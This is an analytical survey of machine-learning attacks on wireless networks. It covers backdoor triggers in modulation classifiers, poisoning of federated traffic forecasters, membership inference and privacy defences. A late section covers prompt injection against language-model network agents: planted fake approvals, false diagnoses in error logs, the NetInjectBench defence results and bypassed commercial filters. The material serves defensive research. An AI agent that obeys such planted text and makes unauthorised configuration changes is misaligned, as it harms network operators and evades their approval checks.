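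*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* describes an attack that manipulates signals before they are transmitted. The signals use OFDM, which sends data on many narrow frequencies at once. These frequencies sometimes add up to a peak that the transmitter's power amplifier cannot reproduce, so the amplifier clips it. The attacker raises samples that are just below the clipping threshold until they clip too, and the extra distortion serves as the trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker predicts this distortion with a neural model of the amplifier and transmits it on top of somebody else's signal.

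| | Phase shift (2019) | Hidden trigger (2023) | Amplifier distortion (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned signals | 10% of all signals | 40% of the target format, 20% of all signals | 5% of all signals |
| Attack success | Over 90% | Almost 100% | About 95% at 8 dB |
| Accuracy on clean signals | Almost unchanged, with 400 poisoned signals | Few errors above −5 dB | Within about 2% of a clean model |
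| Defences that failed | Random rotation (too costly); outlier test when few signals were poisoned | Higher-order statistics | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, activation clustering |
| Defences that worked | Clustering plus a trained classifier | Activation clustering | None of those tested |

The 2026 attack is less physical than its name suggests. The attacker can change amplitudes before transmission without access to the dataset, but also changes the labels, which requires access unless whoever collects the signals trusts the sender to declare the modulation format. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* also assumes that fading does not affect the trigger, and cites the 2019 work for this. However, the trigger in the 2019 work was part of the attacker's own signal, while the 2026 trigger comes from a separate transmitter and has to arrive aligned with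 a signal the attacker does not control.

The results at low signal-to-noise ratios are also hard to explain. With the simulation's settings, only about 6% of a typical OFDM signal's samples lie just below the clipping threshold, and each changes by at most a tenth of that threshold, so the trigger is at least 29 dB weaker than the signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −8 dB, it is at least 37 dB weaker than the noise, yet the reported success rate is above 92%. A detector that knew the exact pattern and combined all 160 samples would gain only 22 dB. This calculation is rough, but the reported results need independent confirmation.

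*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes a related attack that uses explainable AI to choose where in the signal to put the trigger. These methods estimate which parts of an input matter most to a model.

### Looking for backdoors inside the network

In activation clustering, the defender looks for poisoned examples by passing the training data through the trained network, recording the outputs of the last hidden layer and clustering the outputs for each label into two groups. If the two groups for a label are clearly separate, one of them may be poisoned.

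The detection method is well suited to the hidden trigger. Huang and colleagues designed their poisoned BPSK signals to have the features of a different format, and the closer the match, the further those signals lie from ordinary BPSK. Larger triggers made the attack more effective but also easier to detect. When the trigger is amplifier distortion, the poisoned signals do not form a separate group, because clean signals are distorted too. The 2026 experiment measured a separation score of 0.07, whereas a successful detection should score above 0.4.

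The same experiment tested two other defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that forces the model to give each label, and raises an alarm if one label needs an unusually small pattern. It raised no alarm, because every label scored between 0.92 and 1.13 and the threshold is 2. STRIP disturbs an input repeatedly and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. The variety of predictions, measured as entropy, was nearly the same with the trigger (1.81) as without it (1.83).

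In 2019, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu trained a classifier on clustered data to separate clean signals from poisoned ones, with more than 98% accuracy. A real defender would not have the labelled examples of poisoned signals needed to train it, so the result is less useful than it looks. None of the three attackers designed a trigger to defeat activation clustering, so its successes do not show how well it would work against an attacker who did.

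Training can also make a model ignore triggers. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026) trains a semantic receiver on signals contaminated with independently generated triggers. This greatly reduced the attack's success, even though the defender did not know the exact trigger. The method still assumes that the defender knows roughly what kind of waveform to expect, and the amplifier attack shows how much trigger waveforms can vary.

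### Federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to the clients, which may be phones or base stations. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates and starts another round. With N equally weighted clients,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1/N)·(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)

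where θₜ is the list of model parameters in round t and Δᵢ is the update from client i.

Federated learning appeals to operators whose data comes from many sites. Liang and Zhang describe how the two O-RAN controllers could train models in a cascade without sending raw telemetry to a central store. In *Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN*, Nguyen (2026) used federated learning to train an intrusion detector on records of five kinds of attack. Its accuracy was 94.9%, but its macro-F1 score, which weights every class equally, was 81.1%. The detector therefore probably did much worse on some kinds of attack than on others.

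In federated learning, the server never receives the participants' training data, so it can't inspect the examples behind an update. A participant can poison its local data and train normally, or skip the training and send any update it chooses. The second method, called model poisoning, gives the attacker far more control.

Suppose 100 clients are training a model and 99 of them want to raise one parameter by 0.1. The last client is malicious and wants to lower it by 1. If it sends −1, the average is

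(99·0.1 − 1)/100 = 0.089

and the attack has almost no effect. If it multiplies its update by 100, the average is

(99·0.1 − 100)/100 = −0.901

The multiplication cancels the division by 100, so one client's update outweighs those of the other 99. Near the end of training, when honest updates are small, that client can set the parameters to almost any values.

A limit on the size of updates, called norm-bounding, stops this. The server replaces each update by

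Δᵢ · min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ‖₂)

so no update is longer than τ. With τ = 0.2 in the example, the malicious client can send at most −0.2, and the average is 0.097. In general, one client can contribute at most τ/100 per round and 20 clients together at most τ/5. Their contributions can add up over many rounds, and a lower τ also slows down the honest clients.

### Median, trimmed mean and distance

Other defences replace the average. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −100, the ordinary average is −19.2. The median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean after the server drops one value at each end.

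Distance-based rules compare whole updates. Krum adds up the distances from each update to the others and keeps the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum repeats this selection several times and averages the selected updates.

These rules limit the attacker's influence but do not remove it. If 20 of 100 clients send extremely low values, the median falls between the 30th and 31st lowest of the 80 honest values instead of between the 40th and 41st. For normally distributed values, this shifts the median by about 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction every round.

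Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack called Little Is Enough, in which the attacker sends the average of the honest updates plus a small multiple of their standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger when the clients' data is less similar. A base station beside a stadium has quiet weekdays and enormous peaks, while one in a suburb is busy every evening, so their honest updates may point in different directions. If the honest updates vary ten times as much, the malicious update can be ten times as far from the average without looking more unusual.

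Differences between clients' data also make the defences reject useful updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules without any attack, on 1,000 clients with different collections of images. Plain averaging, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, a larger drop from plain averaging than many attacks cause. This is probably because it uses only one client's update per round.

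Privacy protection can conflict with these checks. Updates can leak information about the training data, and Liang and Zhang note that many systems use secure aggregation to conceal individual updates from the server. With only the sum, the server cannot compute a median of the updates or compare distances between them.

### Poisoned traffic forecasts

Operators forecast traffic to decide where to add capacity, so a bad forecast can cause congestion or waste money. *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) was the first systematic study of poisoning forecasting models, under both central and distributed training. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) objected that the earlier attack required control of genuine base stations, and proposed adding fake ones instead.

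Each fake station in their attack sends the server the model

θ_fake = θₜ + η·(θ̂ − θₜ)

where θ̂ is a fixed base model and η starts at 10 and can rise towards 20. The stations need only the models that the server sends out, and do not know the aggregation rule. Plain averaging fails quickly under this attack. If the fake stations make up a share s of the total and the honest stations leave the model unchanged, then

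θₜ₊₁ − θ̂ = (1 − s·η)·(θₜ − θ̂)

With s = 0.2 and η = 20, the factor is −3, so in each round the model overshoots the base model and ends up three times as far from it as before.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on mobile internet traffic from 100 cells in Milan. Without an attack, the mean absolute error was 0.211 under plain averaging. With 20% fake stations, the error reached 100, the highest value they recorded, under averaging and all seven established robust rules they tried, including the median, trimmed mean and Krum. Under the median rule, the error was only 0.229 with 5% fake stations and 0.258 with 10%.

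The failure of the median is surprising. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the error under the median from 0.501 to at least 100, even though the median can never leave the range of the honest values when 20% of stations are fake. Once a fake value is outside that range, making it more extreme has no further effect on that round. Errors may build up from round to round, but the result is worth checking.

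Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence, GLID. For each parameter, it discards values too far from the mean, normally more than three standard deviations, and gives more weight to values near the mean. With GLID, the forecast error stayed at 0.211 or 0.212 under five other attacks, but under their own attack it was 72.4, more than 300 times the normal error, which made the forecast useless.

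A gap in the three-deviation rule may explain this. If a fifth of the stations send the same extreme value and the rest agree with each other, the fake value also inflates the standard deviation, so it always lies exactly two standard deviations from the mean. The rule can exclude such a group only if the group makes up less than a tenth of the stations. GLID's success against the other attacks suggests that the tested version trimmed more than this rule would.

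The reported errors are also inconsistent. A mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, but for GLID under this attack Zhang and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.5 and a mean absolute error of 72.4, whose square is about 5,240. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the attack breaks the forecast than of the error's size. *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2024) applies the same attack and defence to digital twins, which are live simulated copies of a network.

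### How many clients an attacker could control

Zhang and colleagues argue that fake base stations are cheap because open-source software can imitate a real one. That is a good argument about deceiving nearby phones, but the training server also has to accept the fake station as a participant. An operator should have a list of its own base stations and a way to authenticate them, so getting 20 false entries onto a list of 100 would be a serious security failure in itself.

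Other studies make similar assumptions. *WeiDetect* (2025), a defence for federated intrusion detection, assumes that up to a third of participants may be compromised, but that they can alter only their local traffic data and must keep it realistic. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) poisons between 5% and 40% of a dataset on an O-RAN testbed.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were compromised. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who control the model updates, because controlling updates requires breaking into each device.

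Random client selection protects the model when so few phones are compromised. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but this seems too strong. On a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy under plain averaging from 85.4% to 76.4%. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point at realistic percentages of compromised clients.

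These percentages suit a model trained on millions of phones. If 100 base stations train the model instead, one compromised station is 1% of the total and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely among small groups of organisations, which have contracts and professionally maintained software. In a mobile network, a shared supplier is probably the more plausible danger. If one vendor's software runs at a third of the sites, a single malicious release could compromise all of those clients at once. An attacker with that much access might not bother with poisoning, though, since they could use the software to disrupt the sites directly.

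*BadSampler* (2024) disputes that realistic limits make poisoning harmless. Its attack on robust aggregation exploits catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it has learned as it trains on new data. The paper reports that its experiments stay within the production ranges set out by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

### Attackers who know the aggregation rule

Researchers have tested norm-bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against attackers who know which rule the server uses. In the model-poisoning attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker trains the model to increase its errors. The attacker then scales the resulting update to different sizes, runs the server's rule on each and sends the one that changes the rule's output most. Against norm-bounding, the attacker also knows the norm limit τ and scales the update to exactly that limit.

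With 0.1% of clients compromised, 5,000 rounds of this attack had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and reduced accuracy by less than 5% under norm-bounding. With 10% compromised, which is well above the realistic range for phones, the attacks did substantial damage. At that level, the trimmed mean did worse than norm-bounding on a handwriting dataset, although it has stronger mathematical guarantees and takes more computation.

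These tests used images, handwriting and shopping records. Defences built for networks have faced weaker attackers. *WeiDetect* assumes that the attacker cannot access the aggregation process, and Zhang and colleagues broke their own defence with an attacker who did not know the rule.

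## Extracting models and training data

Federated learning keeps raw data with the clients, but their updates and the finished model can still leak information about that data. An attacker who sees enough of a model's decisions can also copy the model.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker observes |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A working copy of the model | Inputs and the resulting decisions |
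| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training set | The record, and the model's response to it |
| Model inversion | What the training data for a label or person looked like | The model's scores or parameters |
| Gradient leakage | The records behind one client's update | The update, and the model the client started from |

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places membership inference and data reconstruction on a continuum, because both exploit what a model has memorised.

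In a radio network, an attacker can often see a model's outputs only through the behaviour of the device that uses the model. If a base station starts exchanging data with another device, the base station's classifier has probably labelled that device "authorised".

*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) describes a malicious xApp that searches the controller's shared database for leftover training data. If it finds any, it can read the data directly instead of inferring it from the model.

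### Copying a model from its decisions

To extract a model, the attacker collects inputs and decisions, trains a surrogate on these pairs and compares the two models on new inputs. The usual measure of success is fidelity:

fidelity = share of inputs x for which f̂(x) = f(x)

where f is the target and f̂ is the copy. As *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains, fidelity measures agreement with the target rather than with the truth, so a good copy also repeats the target's mistakes. Over the air, the two models receive the same transmission through different channels, so the attacker needs them to give it the same label.

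With a new spectrogram arriving every half second, the malicious xApp from Gajjar and colleagues could collect the 3,000 pairs it needed by watching a controller for 25 minutes.

High fidelity can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 99% of flows are harmless, a "copy" that labels every flow harmless agrees with a good intrusion detector about 99% of the time.

Fidelity also poorly predicts whether a copy will produce useful perturbations, as Gajjar and colleagues' surrogates showed. An example suggests why. Suppose authorised devices always have strong signals and a positive phase shift, while other devices have neither. A classifier that uses only power and one that uses only phase will agree on every ordinary signal, but a perturbation that changes the phase fools only the second. *RADEP* (2025) notes that some attackers just want to avoid paying for access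 to a model, and for them agreement on ordinary inputs is enough.

### Membership inference over the air

Models tend to fit their training records better than new ones, so an unusually confident or accurate answer suggests that a record was in the training set. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats*, presented the first attack of this kind on a wireless classifier:

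1. A base station trains a neural network to admit authorised devices, using 16 phase and 16 power measurements per signal.
2. The attacker records signals through its own channel and notes which devices go on to communicate with the base station.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on these signals and labels.
4. A second network takes a signal and its label and estimates whether the base station trained on that signal.

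The attack was right 88.62% of the time when the authorised devices' signals were strong (10 dB) and 77.01% when they were weak (3 dB), compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 71.71% when the devices differed only in power and 62.83% when they differed only in phase.

These figures mix easy and hard cases. *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021), the longer version of the study, explains that the base station trained on QPSK signals from authorised devices and BPSK signals from others. Half of the non-members in the test were QPSK signals from unauthorised devices, a combination missing from the training set, so the attacker could rule them out without detecting any memorisation. BPSK signals were equally easy to recognise as members. If half of the members were BPSK and the attack got every easy case right,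 its accuracy on the rest was about 77% for strong signals and 54% for weak ones.

A second experiment reached 97.88%, but all its non-members came from a device the classifier had never encountered, so the attacker could succeed by recognising an unfamiliar device. New signals from the 20 training devices would have been a harder test. The attacker also already knew the membership of 2,000 signals and overheard the classifier's full scores, which the base station in this scenario sends to each device.

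According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), researchers now prefer a stricter measure than average accuracy: how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. In the strong-signal experiment, the attack found 85.7% of members but also flagged 8.5% of non-members. If 8,000 of 100,000 signals were members, it would flag about 6,900 members and 7,800 non-members, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong.

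Attack methods have also improved since 2021. The strongest ones train hundreds of shadow models, whose training data the attacker knows, to learn how members of the training data differ from non-members. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with less than 5% of the computation, by training a few models to imitate the target. The early radio results could therefore understate the risk in some cases and overstate it in others.

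Hiding all of a model's outputs may not protect its training data when an attacker can get close to the device. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) infers membership in the training set from the power a small processor uses while running a model, without access to the model's scores or labels. The attack threatens sensors in public places more than a classifier in a locked equipment room.

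### What a positive result reveals

A positive result means the training set probably contained a signal with a particular waveform, sent by a device with particular hardware traits and received through a particular channel. Because the channel depends on position, the result may also suggest where the device was.

Shi and Sagduyu suggest that an attacker could use this information to imitate an authorised device. But their attacker has already seen which devices the base station admits, so membership information adds little. The attacker would also have to reproduce the device's power and phase through a different channel.

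The privacy risk is more serious when membership in the training set is itself sensitive. If a Wi-Fi dataset contains only recordings of patients with a breathing disorder, a positive membership test reveals the person's diagnosis. The attacker must already have the recording, or something close to it, to run the test.

### Memorised journeys

Mobility models predict where a person will go next from where they have been. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) tested how much these models memorise. They used three datasets, including mobile-network records from Shanghai and Shenzhen, and trained each model on 2,000 three-day trajectories. They then compared the probability the model gave each training trajectory with the probabilities it gave at least 100 unseen trajectories with similar movements.

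With a simple LSTM, 67% of the training trajectories in Shenzhen, 21.8% in Shanghai and 88.9% in a Japanese dataset of smartphone locations ranked in the top tenth of their comparison group. The share would be about 10% if the model treated seen and unseen trajectories alike.

Some of this gap may not come from memorising individuals. The comparison trajectories had similar shapes to the training trajectories but could pass through different places. The Japanese dataset has over 30,000 locations, so many comparison trajectories probably included places that the 2,000 training trajectories never visited, and any model would give those places a low probability. The training trajectories were also the most central in their groups, which may make them easier to predict. Training a second model without a given trajectory and checking whether that trajectory's rank fell would separate these effects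 from memorisation.

In Shenzhen, people with regular routines were the most exposed. Small models were not safer, since the model with the highest average memorisation score had internal representations of only 10 numbers. It predicted the next location correctly 32% of the time, while the most accurate model, at 92.7%, had one of the lowest memorisation scores.

Kouam and colleagues also tested data extraction, in which the attacker knows part of a trajectory and tries to recover the rest. In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker has the whole trajectory and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. In one extraction test, the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a 72-hour trajectory and searched for likely continuations. In another, the attacker knew someone's home and ranked possible workplaces. In Shanghai, trajectories with higher memorisation scores tended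 to take fewer guesses to recover, but the relationship was weaker in some other data. An attacker could also guess many workplaces from general commuting patterns, even if the model had memorised no one.

Wireless foundation models raise similar questions on a larger scale. Khan and colleagues describe models trained on CSI and I/Q samples, either to fill in hidden parts of a signal or to recognise which samples belong together (contrastive learning). Published membership tests of these models are hard to find.

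The closest comparison may be a study of heart recordings. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) attacked embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent its input. For contrastive models trained on the two smallest groups of patients, the attack identified every participant whose data was used in training, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Models trained to fill in gaps in the recordings often leaked less through their embeddings than through their reconstruction errors. These results may not carry over to radio signals, but an operator should still test a foundation model's embeddings before sharing them.

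### Inversion and gradient leakage

In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that fits what the model has learned about a label or person:

maximise log p(y | x) − λ·R(x) over x

Here p(y | x) is the model's confidence in label y, and R(x) penalises unrealistic inputs. Inverting a device classifier this way might recover the typical power and phase of one device's signals. The result is often closer to an average than to any one training record. Kouam and colleagues cite an inversion attack that reconstructed parts of users' trajectories from personalised mobility models.

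Gradient leakage can recover an exact record. Suppose a network's first layer computes z = Wx + b and a client calculates its update from a single record x. The gradients are

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z)·xᵀ and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives the record x, provided that the entry is not zero. If the record is (12, 5, 8) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the weight gradients are (6, 2.5, 4), and dividing them by 0.5 returns the record.

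When the client computes its update from several records, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them. The attacker can instead search for artificial records that would produce the same update, but this gets harder as the client uses more records and training steps. Encrypting the connection does not help, because the attacker is usually the training server or someone who has broken into it.

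### Limiting outputs and queries

A model that returns only a label reveals less than one that returns scores. Shi and Sagduyu tested a compromise in which the base station alters the scores just enough to fool a simulated membership inference attack. The top-scoring label stays the same, so classification accuracy is unaffected. The real attacker's accuracy fell from 97.88% to 50% because the attack classified every signal as a member.

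However, the attacker did not retrain on the altered scores. The simulated attack still reached 62%, so these scores may contain some usable information. In the first experiment, the defence reduced the attack's accuracy by only about 5%, probably because the attacker relied on admission decisions, which the defence leaves unchanged.

Query limits slow down an attacker who has to submit inputs, although the attacker can partly compensate by choosing each query carefully. They do nothing against an attacker who only watches which devices get service, or against an xApp that reads the database. The operator could counter the xApp by preventing any application from reading both the inputs and the decisions of another model.

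### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what a procedure releases. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of possible outcomes S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not a perturbation budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual training method clips each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to the sum.

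The definition limits membership inference directly:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee at that false-positive rate.

Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing*, measured how adding noise to Wi-Fi features before sharing them affects activity recognition and privacy. With ε = 1, the macro-F1 score for recognising activities fell from 86.4% to 81.3% when they added less noise to the most useful features, and to 76.1% when they spread the noise evenly. Adding less noise to the most useful features also reduced an attacker's accuracy at identifying which of six people was present from 82.5% to 35.8%. The membership attack's score fell from 0.713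 to 0.559, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

An F1 score of 81.3% across nine activities looks too high for the stated privacy guarantee. If ε = 1 covers everything released about a three-second recording, even an ideal classifier could correctly answer a yes-or-no question about it at most e/(1 + e), or 73%, of the time when both answers are equally likely. The noise may therefore have protected the recordings less than ε suggests.

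The guarantee also applies to a single recording rather than to a person. In the breathing experiment, a two-minute session contains 20 windows. If ε is 1 for each window, adding the values gives ε = 20 for the session, which is almost no guarantee. More careful accounting can give a lower total. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists differential privacy among the technologies that standards bodies are discussing for 6G. Any standard would have to specify whether the guarantee covers a measurement, a session or a user.

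### Secure aggregation and poisoning

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three base stations have updates of 2, 5 and −1. The first pair shares the number 10, the first and third share −4, and the second and third share 7:

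station 1 sends 2 + 10 − 4 = 8

station 2 sends 5 − 10 + 7 = 2

station 3 sends −1 + 4 − 7 = −4

The server adds 8, 2 and −4 to get 6, the correct total. The sum is exact apart from rounding, so the model loses almost no accuracy, but the clients have to exchange keys and deal with any client that drops out midway. Secure aggregation does not protect the finished model, which may still reveal members of the training set. If all clients but one share their updates with the server, it can subtract them from the total to find the remaining client's update.

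Real systems draw the random numbers from a very large range and let the arithmetic wrap around, so every masked update looks random. The server then cannot tell a poisoned update of −1,000 from an honest client's update of −1. Median and distance rules cannot catch it either, because they compare individual updates and the masks cancel only in the full sum.

Norm-bounding, which can also help with differential privacy, has the same problem, because the server cannot clip updates it cannot see and a malicious client would not clip its own. One solution is to require a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within the limit, which takes extra computation. Another is to aggregate small groups separately and compare their totals. Smaller groups make a poisoned update easier to spot, but hide each honest client among fewer others.

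## Prompt injection against language-model agents that run networks

The attacks described so far mostly alter numerical data, such as radio samples, packet features or model updates. An operations agent is a language model, so it also takes text as input. An attacker who can insert a few sentences into that text may be able to influence the network without computing a perturbation.

An alarm or an engineer's request starts the agent. It searches logs, tickets, device descriptions and repair manuals, often over several rounds, and proposes a cause and a fix. It then hands the fix to an engineer or calls a configuration tool to apply it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker does not have to break into the configuration tool if they can get an authorised agent to misuse it.

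### Text that the model treats as an instruction

In a prompt injection, someone who controls part of a language model's input tries to replace the model's intended task with one of their own. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model, for example through an operator's customer-service chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in data that the model later reads while working for someone else. Network agents are mainly exposed to indirect injection.

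The weakness comes from the way the model receives its input. Its next tool call is

a = M(s, u, d)

where s is the operator's standing instructions, u is the engineer's request and d is the retrieved data. All three reach the model as one sequence of words, and nothing in the sequence reliably prevents a sentence in d from acting like a sentence in u. The attacker changes d to d′ and succeeds if M(s, u, d′) is a call that nobody authorised.

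An injection is limited by practical constraints, such as the length of a text field, who can write to it and whether anyone reads it, rather than by a budget ε.

The attacker may not even need an account on an internal system. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that manage IT systems. They sent faulty requests to public services so that their own text ended up in the error records. The text gave a believable but false cause for the error and suggested a harmful fix, without telling the agent to abandon its task. The agent then chose that fix as the best way to do its job.

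### A harmless example

Suppose an agent manages the routers in a test laboratory, and someone without permission to configure them wants to turn one router's status light blue.

1. The person edits the router's description to include a false claim that a manager has approved the new colour. The operator could prevent this by restricting who edits the field or by allowing only a fixed list of values.
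2. The router raises an unrelated alarm, and the monitoring system copies the description into it. The system could send only the router's identification number.
3. An engineer asks the agent to investigate, and the agent reads the description along with the error codes. A filter could remove the claim, or the prompt could mark the field as untrusted.
4. The model accepts the claim and requests a configuration change. The request would fail if the agent had only tools for reading.
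5. The software that runs the tools receives the request. It could look for an approved change in the operator's records, find none and refuse.
6. The software could also ask the engineer, who might notice that the colour of a light has nothing to do with the alarm.
7. The tool makes the change. An automatic check could detect the unplanned setting and restore the old one.

The protections in steps 4 to 7 can work even after the text has misled the model.

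### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these protections on 130 synthetic scenarios. Each scenario contains a legitimate task, such as investigating packet loss, and one piece of operational text, which may be a ticket, alert, log, manual excerpt, change note or chat message. The model then chooses one tool call.

The six simulated tools include one each for reading measurements, fetching logs, searching manuals and opening tickets. The other two are more dangerous, because one reveals the network's topology (its internal layout) and the other changes the network's configuration.

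Forty scenarios are ordinary tasks with no attack. Another 40 contain weak attacks, which are open instructions to ignore policy, and 40 contain strong attacks, which imitate authority, for instance with a fake approval or an emergency notice from a supplier. In the last 10, the right action is a configuration change that the operator's records show as approved.

Shayoni and colleagues ran three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in seven settings:

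- No defence: the software runs whatever the model requests.
- Safety prompt: the instructions warn that operational text is untrusted and that high-impact tools need verified approval.
- Self-Reminder: a second warning follows the text.
- Spotlighting: markers show where the untrusted text begins and ends.
- Second-pass judge: the same model reviews the proposed call without seeing the untrusted text or the approval record.
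- Fixed block: the configuration tool is unavailable.
- Policy gate: ordinary code compares the proposed tool, device and change with a trusted record, and checks the approval status, maintenance window and change number.

When the gate refuses a call, it runs a safe one instead, with fetching logs as its first choice.

| Setting | Unsafe, weak attacks | Unsafe, strong attacks | Unsafe, all attacks (95% interval) | Useful action under attack | Approved changes made |
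|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% (77.2–86.8) | 16.7% | 100% |
| Safety prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% (20.5–31.5) | 72.7% | 100% |
| Self-Reminder | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% (16.7–27.3) | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% (13.8–23.7) | 77.5% | Not tested |
| Second-pass judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% (6.6–14.6) | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Fixed block | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% (2.9–8.5) | 94.2% | 0% |
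| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% (0–1.6) | 99.2% | 100% |

Each row covers 240 attack runs (80 scenarios on each of three models), except the safety prompt, which has 238 because two outputs were invalid. The intervals treat these runs as independent, although the three models faced the same scenarios. With only 80 independent cases, the upper limit of the policy gate's interval would be about 4.6%. The approved-change results come from 30 runs, so the interval for the gate's 100% extends down to 88.7%.

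The defences did not reduce how often the agent chose a useful action on ordinary tasks. It did so 96.7% of the time with no defence or with the fixed block, 99.2% with the safety prompt and 98.3% with the gate. The fixed block causes problems only when the network needs a configuration change, because it stops all legitimate changes.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With Spotlighting, Llama made an unsafe call in 1.3% of attack runs and Mistral in 5.0%, but Qwen did so in 48.8%. An operator who changes the underlying model therefore has to test the same prompt again.

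The fixed block also stopped none of the attacks on the network's topology, because it disables only the configuration tool. The safety prompt failed in 11 of these 12 runs, possibly because its strictest rule covers high-impact tools but not sensitive reads.

Something other than the judge probably caused much of the drop in the unsafe rate from 82.5% to 10%, since the judge blocked only 15% of calls. The first pass must already have been much safer, perhaps because it included the safety prompt. The judge may also block legitimate changes, since it cannot see whether a change has approval, but Shayoni and colleagues did not test it on approved changes.

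### What the gate's perfect score means

The gate's score depends on the approval records being correct, because if an attacker could alter them, the gate would approve the attacker's change. None of the attack scenarios came with a valid approval, so correctly written code would refuse every configuration change in them. Shayoni and colleagues checked the code separately with 10 valid records and 90 containing one or two errors, such as the wrong device or an expired maintenance window, and it made the right decision on all 100.

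The 99.2% score for useful actions is also less impressive than it looks. The gate replaced 82.5% of the calls in the attack scenarios, and its replacements nearly always counted as useful because fetching logs is a reasonable first step in most investigations. An agent that only fetched logs might do almost as well. The benchmark stops after one call, so it does not measure whether the agent would have found the fault.

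Every defence faced the same 80 attack texts, none of them adapted to the defence, so the results probably overstate how well the prompts and the judge work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against prompt injection.

Rewording the injected text would not help an attacker get past the gate, because the gate does not process that text. An attacker who knew about the gate would instead target the approval records or try to do harm with the tools it does not block.

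Several other conditions limit how far the results apply to a working network. The models are small, and each ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. With no defence, 77% of outputs across all the scenarios needed their format repaired before scoring, and a real tool might have rejected some of those calls. On the other hand, a real agent takes many steps, and a harmless-looking search can return malicious text that affects a later call.

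### Filters and cleaned-up logs

Filters are designed to detect malicious text before the model acts on it. Pasquini and colleagues bypassed two commercial filters, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's PromptGuard-2. A false diagnosis is hard to filter because it resembles the text the agent needs for its work. Even a perfect detector of instructions could miss a log entry that only names the wrong component as the cause of a fault.

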